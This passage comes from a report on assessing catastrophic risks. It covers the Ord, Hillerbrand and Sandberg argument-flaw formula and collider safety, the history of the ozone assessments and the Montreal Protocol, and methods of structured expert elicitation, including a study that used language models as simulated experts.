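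Coverage is also partial, so many of the results may be lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is already too high but not that a system is safe. Benchmarks measure performance in simplified conditions and are weak proxies for success in the real world. There are no past catastrophes to check the final estimates against, and records of near misses are poor.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the annual damage but show the same countermeasure reducing it most. Lewis and colleagues gave similar advice in 1978. The approach is sensible if the models differ substantially, but if they all rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts, matching results are weak evidence. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking single steps with controlled trials, and keeping a list of assumptions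 so that analysts can see when new evidence has overturned one.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

An expert who calculates a probability is giving the chance of the event if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this matters a great deal when the calculated probability is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Then:

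P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, is the only one of these numbers that a safety report normally supplies. Suppose a report puts it at one in a billion (10^-9), the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first term is then about 10^-9, and the second is 0.01 × 0.001 = 10^-5. The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's figure. Refining the calculation until it gave 10^-12 would barely change the total.

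An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction that produced much of the energy, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

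Ord and colleagues looked at retractions in a medical database to estimate how often published arguments are flawed. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. Physics may have a lower error rate than medicine, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

Their test case was the safety of particle colliders. Critics feared that collisions at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York, or later at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, might produce a black hole or a clump of "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar or more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

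Several of the safety arguments contained mistakes. One review team at first said that an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the probability of catastrophe left "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised its analysis, the team revised the limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped judging what risk was acceptable, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Dar, De Rujula and colleagues calculated a limit of 2 in a billion per year for Brookhaven, using about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, far above the limit. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the cosmic-ray argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although no one could have observed its destruction.

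Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. They argued first that any black holes would evaporate. Second, they argued that stable black holes would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped any that cosmic rays had made. Third, they argued that black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. In a talk, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) responds that how low a risk anyone can claim depends mostly on the chance of an error in the assessment.

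Ord and colleagues answer several objections to their formula. A flaw in an argument could mean that the risk is lower than stated, but an estimate of one in a billion has far more room to be too low than too high. No argument is certain, but a second, independent one helps. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the 10^-5 in the example falls to about 10^-8. Critics also say that the reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous.

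The 1% is harder to justify. If a proof of safety turns out to be flawed, assessors return to whatever probability they assigned before reading it, which for an exotic physical catastrophe might be far below 1%. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this number should be, yet it largely determines the answer. Correcting a flaw can also lower the limit on the risk, as it did when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw they had found and obtained a new limit of 10^-12 per year. The collider near Geneva has since run for years without harm, but that record is far too short to distinguish a risk of 10^-5 from one of 10^-9.

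The formula is therefore more useful for exposing false confidence than for estimating risk. Its effect depends on the size of the original estimate. With the same chance of a flaw and the same 1% risk if flawed, an estimate of 10% falls only to 9.99%. An assessment body that puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at several per cent can therefore largely ignore the correction, but a developer who claims that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one needs to account for it.

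## The ozone assessments, 1974 to 1988

For more than a decade, scientists assessed the danger that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) posed to the ozone layer without having measured any ozone loss. They relied on a proposed mechanism, laboratory experiments and computer models. Later measurements confirmed the mechanism but also revealed a large loss that the models had not predicted.

### A prediction from chemistry

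Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on what happens to CFCs after they escape from spray cans and refrigerators. The gases are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions:

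- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule.
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂. A free oxygen atom pulls that oxygen away, and the chlorine can start again.

Because the cycle of reactions that destroys ozone releases the chlorine again, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The cycle pauses when chlorine becomes part of a less reactive molecule, such as hydrogen chloride, which chemists call a reservoir. The loss of ozone depends on how much chlorine is in reservoirs, and that depends on dozens of other reactions. In 1974 chemists had measured the rates of some of these reactions badly and others not at all.

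### The Academy's changing estimates

Between 1976 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of ozone loss. Each was for a steady state, the point at which the atmosphere would destroy CFCs as fast as people released them, and assumed that emissions would continue at about the current rate. Reaching steady state would take more than a century, and CFC concentrations would rise throughout. At 1980 emission rates, for example, the concentration of CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, would have risen from 170 parts per trillion to about 800.

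| Report | Estimated eventual ozone loss | Range | Main change in the chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 6–7.5% | 2–20% | Chemists added chlorine nitrate, a reservoir they had overlooked |
| 1979 | 16.5% | 5–28% | A reaction that produces hydroxyl proved much faster than assumed |
| 1982 | No single figure | 5–9% | Reactions that remove hydroxyl also proved faster |
| 1984 | No single figure | 2–4% | Chemists revised the reaction rates again |

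The Academy's panels gave the 1976 and 1979 ranges roughly a 95% chance of containing the true value. The 1982 and 1984 ranges are narrower, but they show only how far different models' results diverged, so they do not indicate growing certainty.

Modellers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California recalculated the ozone loss almost every year for the same assumed emissions, so the differences between their results reflect changes in the modelled chemistry. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in the 1985 international assessment, lists calculated losses of 14% in 1975, 7% in 1977, 19% in 1979, 5% in 1981, 4% in 1984 and 7% in 1985.

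They trace most of the changes after 1977 to hydroxyl (OH), a highly reactive fragment of the water molecule. Hydroxyl breaks up hydrogen chloride, which frees the chlorine to destroy ozone again. It also turns some of the nitrogen oxides in aircraft exhaust into nitric acid, which does not attack ozone. With more hydroxyl, the model therefore predicted a larger ozone loss from CFCs and a smaller one from aircraft exhaust. The predicted effect of a large fleet of high-flying aircraft went from a 10% loss in 1974 to a 4% gain in 1978 and back to a 7% loss in 1981. Johnston and colleagues urged scientists to measure hydroxyl between 20 and 30 kilometres up, where the predictions were most sensitive to it.

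### What a policymaker could have concluded

In 1976 the Academy's committee thought that some regulation would almost certainly become necessary, but advised the government to wait up to two years for better measurements. Within weeks, federal agencies announced that they would restrict spray cans anyway, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all of them. Manufacturers could switch to pumps or other gases at little cost, so even a modest probability of serious harm justified the ban. Waiting would not have settled the matter, since the Academy's next estimate of ozone loss was more than twice as high and had a wider range.

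The 1979 estimate strengthened the case for restricting refrigerants, foams and solvents as well. But Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that a British government study considered such estimates of doubtful significance. The Belgian atmospheric scientist Guy Brasseur compared the official reports of the period and found that they sometimes differed sharply. A government that did not want to act could usually cite one of these reports in support of its position.

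By 1984 the danger looked much smaller. *The Hole Story* (1992), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, complained that the predictions had "fluctuated wildly" and noted that by 1984 the Academy had concluded that total ozone might increase. The calculations that showed an increase included other gases as well as CFCs. Methane helps lock chlorine into hydrogen chloride, and carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. The predicted increase therefore depended on how fast each gas accumulated, and a global average could hide large losses in some regions.

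A 1982 Academy report, cited in the Los Angeles Times (1986), predicted 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer for every 1% of ozone lost. At that rate, even a 2% loss, the low end of the 1984 range, would cause at least 24,000 additional cases.

A policymaker who followed each new estimate would have tightened controls in 1979 and relaxed them in 1984, when the ozone layer over Antarctica was already thinning every spring. The wide range from 1976 was a better guide because it included all the Academy's later estimates. The 1979 range, stated as 95% certain, lay entirely above the Academy's 1984 range.

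### The 1985 assessment

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, worked with NASA, the UN Environment Programme and others on *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, an assessment published in early 1986. About 150 scientists from 11 countries took part. Governments now had a joint international report to consult alongside their national ones.

Published model studies were hard to compare because each used its own assumptions. Johnston and colleagues therefore gave several modelling groups the same reaction rates and scenarios. One group worked for DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. With constant CFC emissions and no change in other gases, the simpler models gave eventual ozone losses of 5% to 9%.

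The more important calculations allowed for growth in CFC emissions, at 0%, 1.5% and 3% a year. The modellers described these scenarios as typical but not necessarily the most likely. At 3% a year, emissions would be about eight times as high after 70 years. The Livermore model then gave a 10% loss of ozone that was still growing quickly, even with methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide rising too. Without sustained growth in CFCs, the simpler models showed little change in global average ozone for several decades.

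Several models also showed the loss accelerating once there was more chlorine than reactive nitrogen in the stratosphere. DuPont's own modellers calculated that 18 parts per billion of chlorine would destroy 4.5% of the ozone if nitrogen was plentiful, but 45% if it was scarce. Models that included latitude did not show this acceleration over the same range of chlorine, but they gave larger average losses, with the worst near the poles.

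In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the environmental policy scholar Edward Parson gives the 1985 assessment much of the credit for the treaty that followed. He argues that its broad international authorship made it hard to dismiss, and that its results for growing emissions changed the debate. Opponents of regulation could no longer rely on the low estimates for constant emissions, because production had started to grow again.

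The timing fits his account. In September 1986, before anyone had established what was causing the hole over Antarctica, an alliance of American companies that made or used CFCs dropped its opposition to international limits. DuPont went further and called for a worldwide cap on emissions. It would also have found it awkward to reject calculations its own staff had contributed to.

But other explanations fit the timing too. A WMO chronology lists an earlier international assessment in 1981, which led to no comparable change, so international authorship cannot have been enough. The ozone hole was already alarming the public by 1986. DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its mind. According to Dialogue Earth, it had 25% of the CFC market in the late 1970s, in 1980 it patented a process for making a leading substitute, and it applied for more than 20 further patents around the time of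 the treaty. Regulation would create a market for these products. Parson's explanation is plausible for the growth calculations, which gave governments a reason to act that did not depend on settling the chemistry. But the assessment was probably one of several causes.

Its reassurance about constant emissions was also mistaken, as measurements from Antarctica were already beginning to show.

### The hole that the models missed

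In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their stations was falling sharply each southern spring. They found the decline in routine ground measurements, which the Survey had made since the 1950s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as possible errors, which researchers had not finished checking.

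Johnston and colleagues summarised the paper's finding as an ozone loss of 5% to 30% compared with 1957–73, depending on the season. In one of their models, the loss for the same region was 2% to 3%. They called it "premature" to do more than note the paper and recommend close attention to it.

The models left out reactions on surfaces. In the Antarctic winter, strong winds circle the pole and trap air so cold that thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react with each other on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone until the air warms and mixes with air from outside. Most of this loss happens between about 12 and 20 kilometres up, whereas the models had put the largest percentage losses near 40 kilometres.

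Johnston and colleagues listed the reaction among several that were very slow between gases but fast on the walls of laboratory equipment, and said it might also take place on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere. They left these reactions out because nobody had measured them well enough to quantify them. In 1986 two members of their panel, Susan Solomon and Donald Wuebbles, joined Rowland and another colleague in proposing that reactions on polar clouds explained the ozone hole.

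Leaving out a process for lack of data amounts to setting its effect at zero. None of the assessment's uncertainty calculations corrected for this. In one exercise, modellers ran a model 329 times with reaction rates drawn at random from within their measurement errors. The average predicted ozone loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. When they kept only the 125 runs that matched measurements of three gases at 25 kilometres, the average fell to 3.0% and the standard deviation to 2.2 points. The screening removed unrealistic combinations of rates but could not correct for reactions missing from the model.

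In a similar exercise at Livermore, analysts dropped two of 100 pairs of runs because their extreme ozone losses would have dominated the statistics. Those runs also implied far less nitrogen than scientists had measured, which was a physical reason to doubt them. An assessment body that removes unlikely, extreme results should report them and explain why it removed them, as these analysts did.

### A treaty before the cause was known

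Governments agreed to cut CFCs before scientists had established what caused the hole:

- **March 1985:** Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to any cuts. Farman's paper had not yet appeared.
- **16 September 1987:** They adopted the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.
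- **August and September 1987:** While the final negotiations were under way, research aircraft flying from Chile into the hole found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was highest. Scientists announced the first results two weeks after governments had adopted the Protocol.
- **March 1988:** The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of more than 100 scientists led by NASA, concluded that chlorine from human activity was the main cause of the hole. It also found that ozone had declined by 1.7% to 3% over much of the northern hemisphere since 1969, with larger losses in winter than the models predicted.

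Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that delegates to the Montreal talks did not discuss the Antarctic ozone hole. It may still have influenced them, since they and their governments could read about it in the newspapers. But they could not use it as proof that CFCs were to blame, because some scientists still thought that changing winds might explain it.

The Ozone Trends Panel's announcement changed DuPont's position. The company had refused to stop making CFCs earlier that month, but within two weeks of the announcement it promised to phase them out. Halving emissions would not have stopped their concentrations from rising, because CFCs survive in the atmosphere for decades or longer. Half the 1980 emissions of CFC-11 would still have raised its concentration to around 400 parts per trillion, more than twice the 1980 level. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out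 in London in 1990 and brought the deadline forward in Copenhagen in 1992.

Later research has supported the panel's conclusion about the cause of the ozone hole. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) describes man-made substances as the primary cause and notes signs that ozone is recovering.

### The recovery so far

The most recent assessment published in full dates from 2022. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the assessment's main finding was that, if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world. The executive summary of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is also worth checking for up-to-date figures, and is available ahead of the full report due at the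 end of the year.

Recovery is uneven from year to year. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, averaging about 25 million square kilometres around its peak. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties, attributes the hole's size mainly to unusually strong polar winds and considers the long-term recovery on track.

An unchecked assumption may still delay the ozone layer's recovery. The Montreal Protocol exempts CFCs and related gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because governments assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. The 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Reimann, Western and colleagues argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026)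 that these leaks are delaying the recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), such leaks and space debris could delay it by up to a decade.

### What transfers to other risks

Those assessing the risks of AI or engineered pathogens can copy much of the 1985 assessment's method. They can give competing models the same inputs, include modellers from industry, and calculate what happens if the dangerous activity keeps growing. They should also list the processes they have left out, and say how large the effect could be if one of them turned out to matter.

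The conditions that made the ozone assessments useful to governments would be hard to reproduce for AI. The harm was a change in a single quantity, the amount of ozone in the atmosphere, which outsiders could measure. A small team in Antarctica could therefore discover a loss that the models had not predicted. Atmospheric measurements also let scientists check what countries report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, parties to the Montreal Protocol met in November 2026 and discussed a persistent gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and the amounts in the air. Assessors of AI depend on developers for much of their data, and no single measurement would show that loss of control was approaching.

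CFCs also came from a small number of chemical companies, which governments could identify and regulate. The most capable AI models come from a few companies too, but regulating the developer no longer controls a model once its weights are public. Regulating manufacturers would not fully control pathogens either, because they can multiply without a factory.

Users of CFCs mostly wanted cold food or a working spray can, and other chemicals could provide those. Substitutes for general-purpose AI are harder to find because its wide range of abilities is both what users want and part of what makes it dangerous. A narrower system may be enough for some tasks, but a developer that gives up general abilities may lose customers to one that keeps them.

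The Montreal Protocol required governments to review its controls against new assessments at least every four years and allowed them to tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. This made an error in the original target easier to correct. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The two international AI assessments are also due to be updated regularly, but no treaty obliges governments to change limits on AI when the findings change.

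## Running a structured expert elicitation

Experts in many fields are overconfident, as the National Academy's panel was in 1979 about its range for ozone loss. Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgements as probabilities or ranges. It is designed to limit overconfidence and other known biases.

There are several ways to run a structured elicitation. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer in rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds an open discussion between two private estimates. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the experts end by agreeing on one probability distribution. Guidance from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) lets assessors choose a simpler or more elaborate procedure, depending on how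 much time they have.

### Deciding whether to ask

*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. Morgan would reserve it for decisions that cannot wait until scientists know enough. He also points out that on some topics nobody has the kind of knowledge needed for an informed prediction. A panel asked for numbers on such a topic will still produce them.

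Others worry more about assessors who refuse to give numbers. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper on sea-level rise, argues that risk analysts have always worked with insufficient data and unvalidated models, so "deep uncertainty" does not justify returning to unstructured discussion. EFSA holds that experts can quantify their uncertainty about any well-defined question if there is some relevant evidence.

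Both sides want some evidence, so the hard cases are those where it may not be relevant. Virologists asked about a new strain of influenza know how earlier strains spread. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems escaping human control, and Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. Organisers can often get better-informed answers by asking about single steps in the causal chain, such as whether an attacker could enter a network. If nobody has grounds for estimating a decisive step, the assessment body should say so rather than give a number.

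Jackson and colleagues add that elicitation partly makes up for tests of AI systems that fail to capture real-world risk. An assessment body that needs experts to guess at something a better test could measure should also ask for that test.

### Defining the question

Each question needs a date and an event or quantity that someone could check, at least in principle. EFSA's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* gives the example of the probability that no founder population of a pest will enter the European Union within a stated period. A person who knew everything that would happen should be able to answer the question without asking what it meant, which they could not do for "Will AI cause serious harm?"

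Good definitions take time to write. The Forecasting Research Institute spent about six months on the definitions for a tournament on threats to human survival, and its definition of a catastrophe caused by AI took up about three pages.

*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking experts about quantities they might observe directly. A doctor, for example, can be asked how many patients in 100 recover, rather than for the parameter of a statistical model, which doctors never see. The organisers can convert the answers into model parameters afterwards.

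### Choosing and briefing the experts

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that credentials and recommendations from colleagues do not predict how well someone judges uncertain facts. Choosing experts for their fame can also exclude knowledgeable people whom nobody nominated. The paper recommends a group that varies in field, experience, age and gender, as a rough proxy for variety in how its members think.

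Studies of averaged judgements suggest that five to twelve experts are enough. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can move the result a lot, and beyond twelve, each extra person adds little. Discussion is also hard to manage in a larger group, so the usual advice is to recruit four to ten experts, plus a few spares in case some drop out.

Recruiting experts is harder for AI risks because few people understand both AI and a relevant field such as virology. The participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought meaningful estimates required both kinds of expertise. Some suggested superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, as a partial substitute. A mixed panel is a reasonable compromise if the organisers report the specialists' and generalists' answers separately.

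The organisers should have no stake in the answer. Hanea and colleagues recommend that they include one subject specialist, who helps write the questions but does not answer them. The experts who will answer receive a summary of the evidence, an explanation of common biases, and practice questions in the same format as the real ones. Some of the practice questions can be seed questions, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. The experts' answers to these can also help the organisers decide how much weight to give each expert. Hanea and colleagues found no formal study showing that training improves judgements in a structured protocol, although most guidelines recommend it. They cite 20 questions a day as a reasonable load.

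### Getting the estimates

Each expert first answers alone and writes down their reasons. If the experts talked beforehand, they might defer to the most senior or forceful person in the room.

For a quantity, IDEA asks for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best estimate. People who start from a best estimate tend to set their limits too close to it. Suppose the question is how many hospitals in a country will turn ambulances away next year because of a cyberattack, and an expert answers 20, 60 and 30. The organisers then ask how confident she is that the true number lies between 20 and 60. If she says 60%, they can stretch her range to a 90% level so that it is comparable with other people's. They multiply the distance from each limit to the best estimate by 90/60, or 1.5:

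- Lower limit: 30 − 1.5 × (30 − 20) = 15
- Upper limit: 30 + 1.5 × (60 − 30) = 75

Stretching an expert's range to 90% is only a convention, and she might have chosen other limits if asked for a 90% range directly. She should see the new range and have a chance to correct it.

Limits are harder to interpret for a one-off event, such as an AI-assisted attack that starts a pandemic before 2035. A probability already expresses uncertainty, and it is unclear what a range of 1% to 10% around it would mean or how anyone could check it. Hanea and colleagues still recommend asking for limits, because this may prompt experts to consider how they could be wrong, but they would use only the best estimate in later calculations. They admit that this benefit is a sensible intuition that has not been tested enough. When organisers can ask for a frequency instead, such as how many of 100 similar attacks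 would succeed, the limits have a clear meaning.

Next, the experts see one another's answers and reasons. Discussion often shows that two people who seemed to disagree had read the question differently, and the organisers can then reword it. In IDEA, each expert then gives a second estimate in private. Hanea and colleagues report that people in IDEA studies mostly stay close to their first answers and change them only when they hear a good reason.

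The organisers keep both sets of estimates and all the reasons for them, so a later reader can see which evidence an estimate depended on and check whether that evidence still holds.

### How the protocols differ

| Protocol | How experts interact | Where the group's answer comes from | What favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymously, through summaries of answers and reasons | Organisers combine the final round | Rank matters less, and experts can take part from anywhere |
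| IDEA | Open discussion between two private estimates | Organisers combine the second estimates | Misreadings come to light, and readers can see who changed their minds |
| SHELF | Discussion led by a facilitator, after private estimates | The group agrees on one distribution | The decision-maker gets a single answer that the experts have argued through |
| EFSA guidance | Depends on the level of formality | Depends on the method chosen | Assessors can use it even in urgent cases |

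In SHELF, the facilitator asks the experts to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so they do not have to give up their own opinions. If they cannot agree, newer versions of the protocol allow an average instead.

EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) describes formal elicitation, a shorter semi-formal version, and minimal assessment for use when time is very short. Even minimal assessment requires a well-defined question, suitable experts, a review of the evidence, steps to reduce bias, and a record of the reasons.

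A fifth method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, omits the discussion and weights experts by how well they answer seed questions. This keeps their judgements more independent, but the experts can't correct each other's mistakes.

There is little evidence for choosing between these protocols, and Hanea and colleagues know of no comparison large enough to settle the choice. They cite one test in which a group using SHELF did better than its members had individually, but the group had only three people. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* lists old complaints against Delphi, including its sensitivity to ambiguous questions and its search for consensus, along with Cooke's reply that many of these faults come from using the method badly.

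IDEA is probably the best default for a disputed harm with no record, because the second private estimate keeps disagreement visible. Murray and colleagues used it for their models of cyberattacks. Delphi may be better if some experts depend on others on the panel for jobs or funding. SHELF suits a decision-maker who needs a single distribution for a model, as long as the report also includes the individual estimates.

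### Percentages and odds

Even a careful protocol will produce unreliable estimates if the questions are badly worded. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humans would be extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

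Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the result in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He suspects that people who give a low percentage often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

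The lower figures are not necessarily better. The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. When the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant "very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind.

When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. The effect on them is probably smaller, because both groups have more practice with probabilities and many of the experts had already formed a view. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an answer by a factor of 750, enough to reverse many decisions about whether a precaution is worth taking.

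Organisers can ask for very small probabilities in both formats and publish both sets of results. They can also test the formats on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from bee stings, to see which produces more accurate answers. Karger said early results from one such experiment suggested that the format affects accuracy, but the experiment had only a few hundred participants at that point.

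### A question about other people's answers

In 2025 the same institute began a regular survey of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. For one question, the experts read three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) and estimated what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. In its report, the institute then said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

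A predicted share of votes is a different thing from a probability. A pollster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win. One critic worked through what this meant for the panel. Reduce the options to "rapid" and "not rapid", and take a respondent who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid. Because some people will misjudge it, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" even if it is not. The average share she should expect is:

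0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% = 36.1%

Her best answer is therefore about 36%, although she believes the probability is 23%. On the same assumptions, someone who answered 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

The best answer also depends on how answers are scored. The institute used squared error, which rewards giving the average. If it had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the share in the outcome she thought more likely. Few people work this out during a long survey. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread the question.

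The institute's researchers defended the design. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, so a direct question would have no agreed answer to score, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Asking about colleagues also gets useful information from someone who will say "rapid" whatever happens. They also noted that this was one of 18 questions in a report whose main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. They nevertheless corrected the text within weeks, and it now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

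Their point about scoring is fair, but it is a reason to ask two questions, one about each expert's own probability and one that asks for a prediction about the panel, which the institute could score later. The correction makes the description accurate, but it remains unclear which question each respondent thought they were answering.

Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, and that respondents could not answer "none of these". Some panel members, however, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Organisers can find such problems beforehand by having a few people answer a draft and explain the questions in their own words.

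### Language models as stand-ins for experts

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months. A 1990 study of accident risks at five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether language models could do the experts' job. One model played five roles, such as malware analyst or former intelligence analyst. Each role gave an estimate with reasons, the model summarised the answers anonymously, and each role then revised its estimate.

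The true value of a risk is unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their simulated panel on values they could check. For three sets of security tasks, they hid one AI agent's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it in a single round from the other agents' results. Panels simulated with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the agents and tasks, the estimates became much worse, and on two of the three sets they no longer tracked the true values.

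Researchers have repeated three expert studies using AI models in place of the human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI help, and the panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. In a study of ransomware, the models came close to the human medians for probabilities, but less so for open-ended counts such as the number of attackers. In a study of sea-level rise, the models' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2050 under high warming was about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts.

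One disagreement exposed a badly worded question. According to the ransomware briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the average payment, but most of the simulated experts multiplied it by 30% and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median.

The results support using language models to test draft questions and to fill in less important numbers in a large risk model. Language models are also useful for updating old studies. Adding newer observations to the sea-level briefing lowered GPT-5.1's estimates by 11% to 28%, without the need to reconvene a panel.

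The case for replacing human experts with models on the decisive questions is much weaker. Predictions of an AI agent's test score are easier to check than predictions of a catastrophe, and may require different knowledge. The models' agreement with human experts doesn't show that they are accurate, because the humans may be wrong. The models' stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the task set. After seeing the summary, different roles played by the same model gave answers that differed by 0.5 points, while the same role played by different models still differed by 4.4. Five roles played by one model are therefore more like one expert asked five times than a panel of five. Newer models may do better than these two, which are more than a year old, but nobody has true values for these risks to test them against.

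### Faults an outsider can detect

Most of these checks need only the published report and its appendices.

- The report does not print the exact questions, or its summary describes a different question from the one the experts answered.
- Two careful readers could disagree about whether the event had happened, or the question has no end date.
- The report does not explain how the organisers found the experts, how many declined and how many dropped out.
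- There are fewer than five experts, or nearly all of them come from one field or one school of thought.
- The people who ran the discussion work for an organisation that gains from a particular answer.
- Experts had no way to say "I don't know". In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, experts objected that they could choose only "very low confidence", which they considered an important difference.
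- The experts discussed the question before anyone had written down a private estimate.
- Only the combined figure appears, so readers cannot tell a panel that agreed on 5% from one split between 0.1% and 10%.
- The organisers asked for very small probabilities in only one format.
- The report gives numbers without the experts' reasons.
- There were no seed questions or other checks on the experts' accuracy, and the report does not mention this as a limitation.
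- Simulated experts all ran on one model, or the report presents the spread of their answers as a measure of uncertainty.

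## Combining experts' judgements into one distribution

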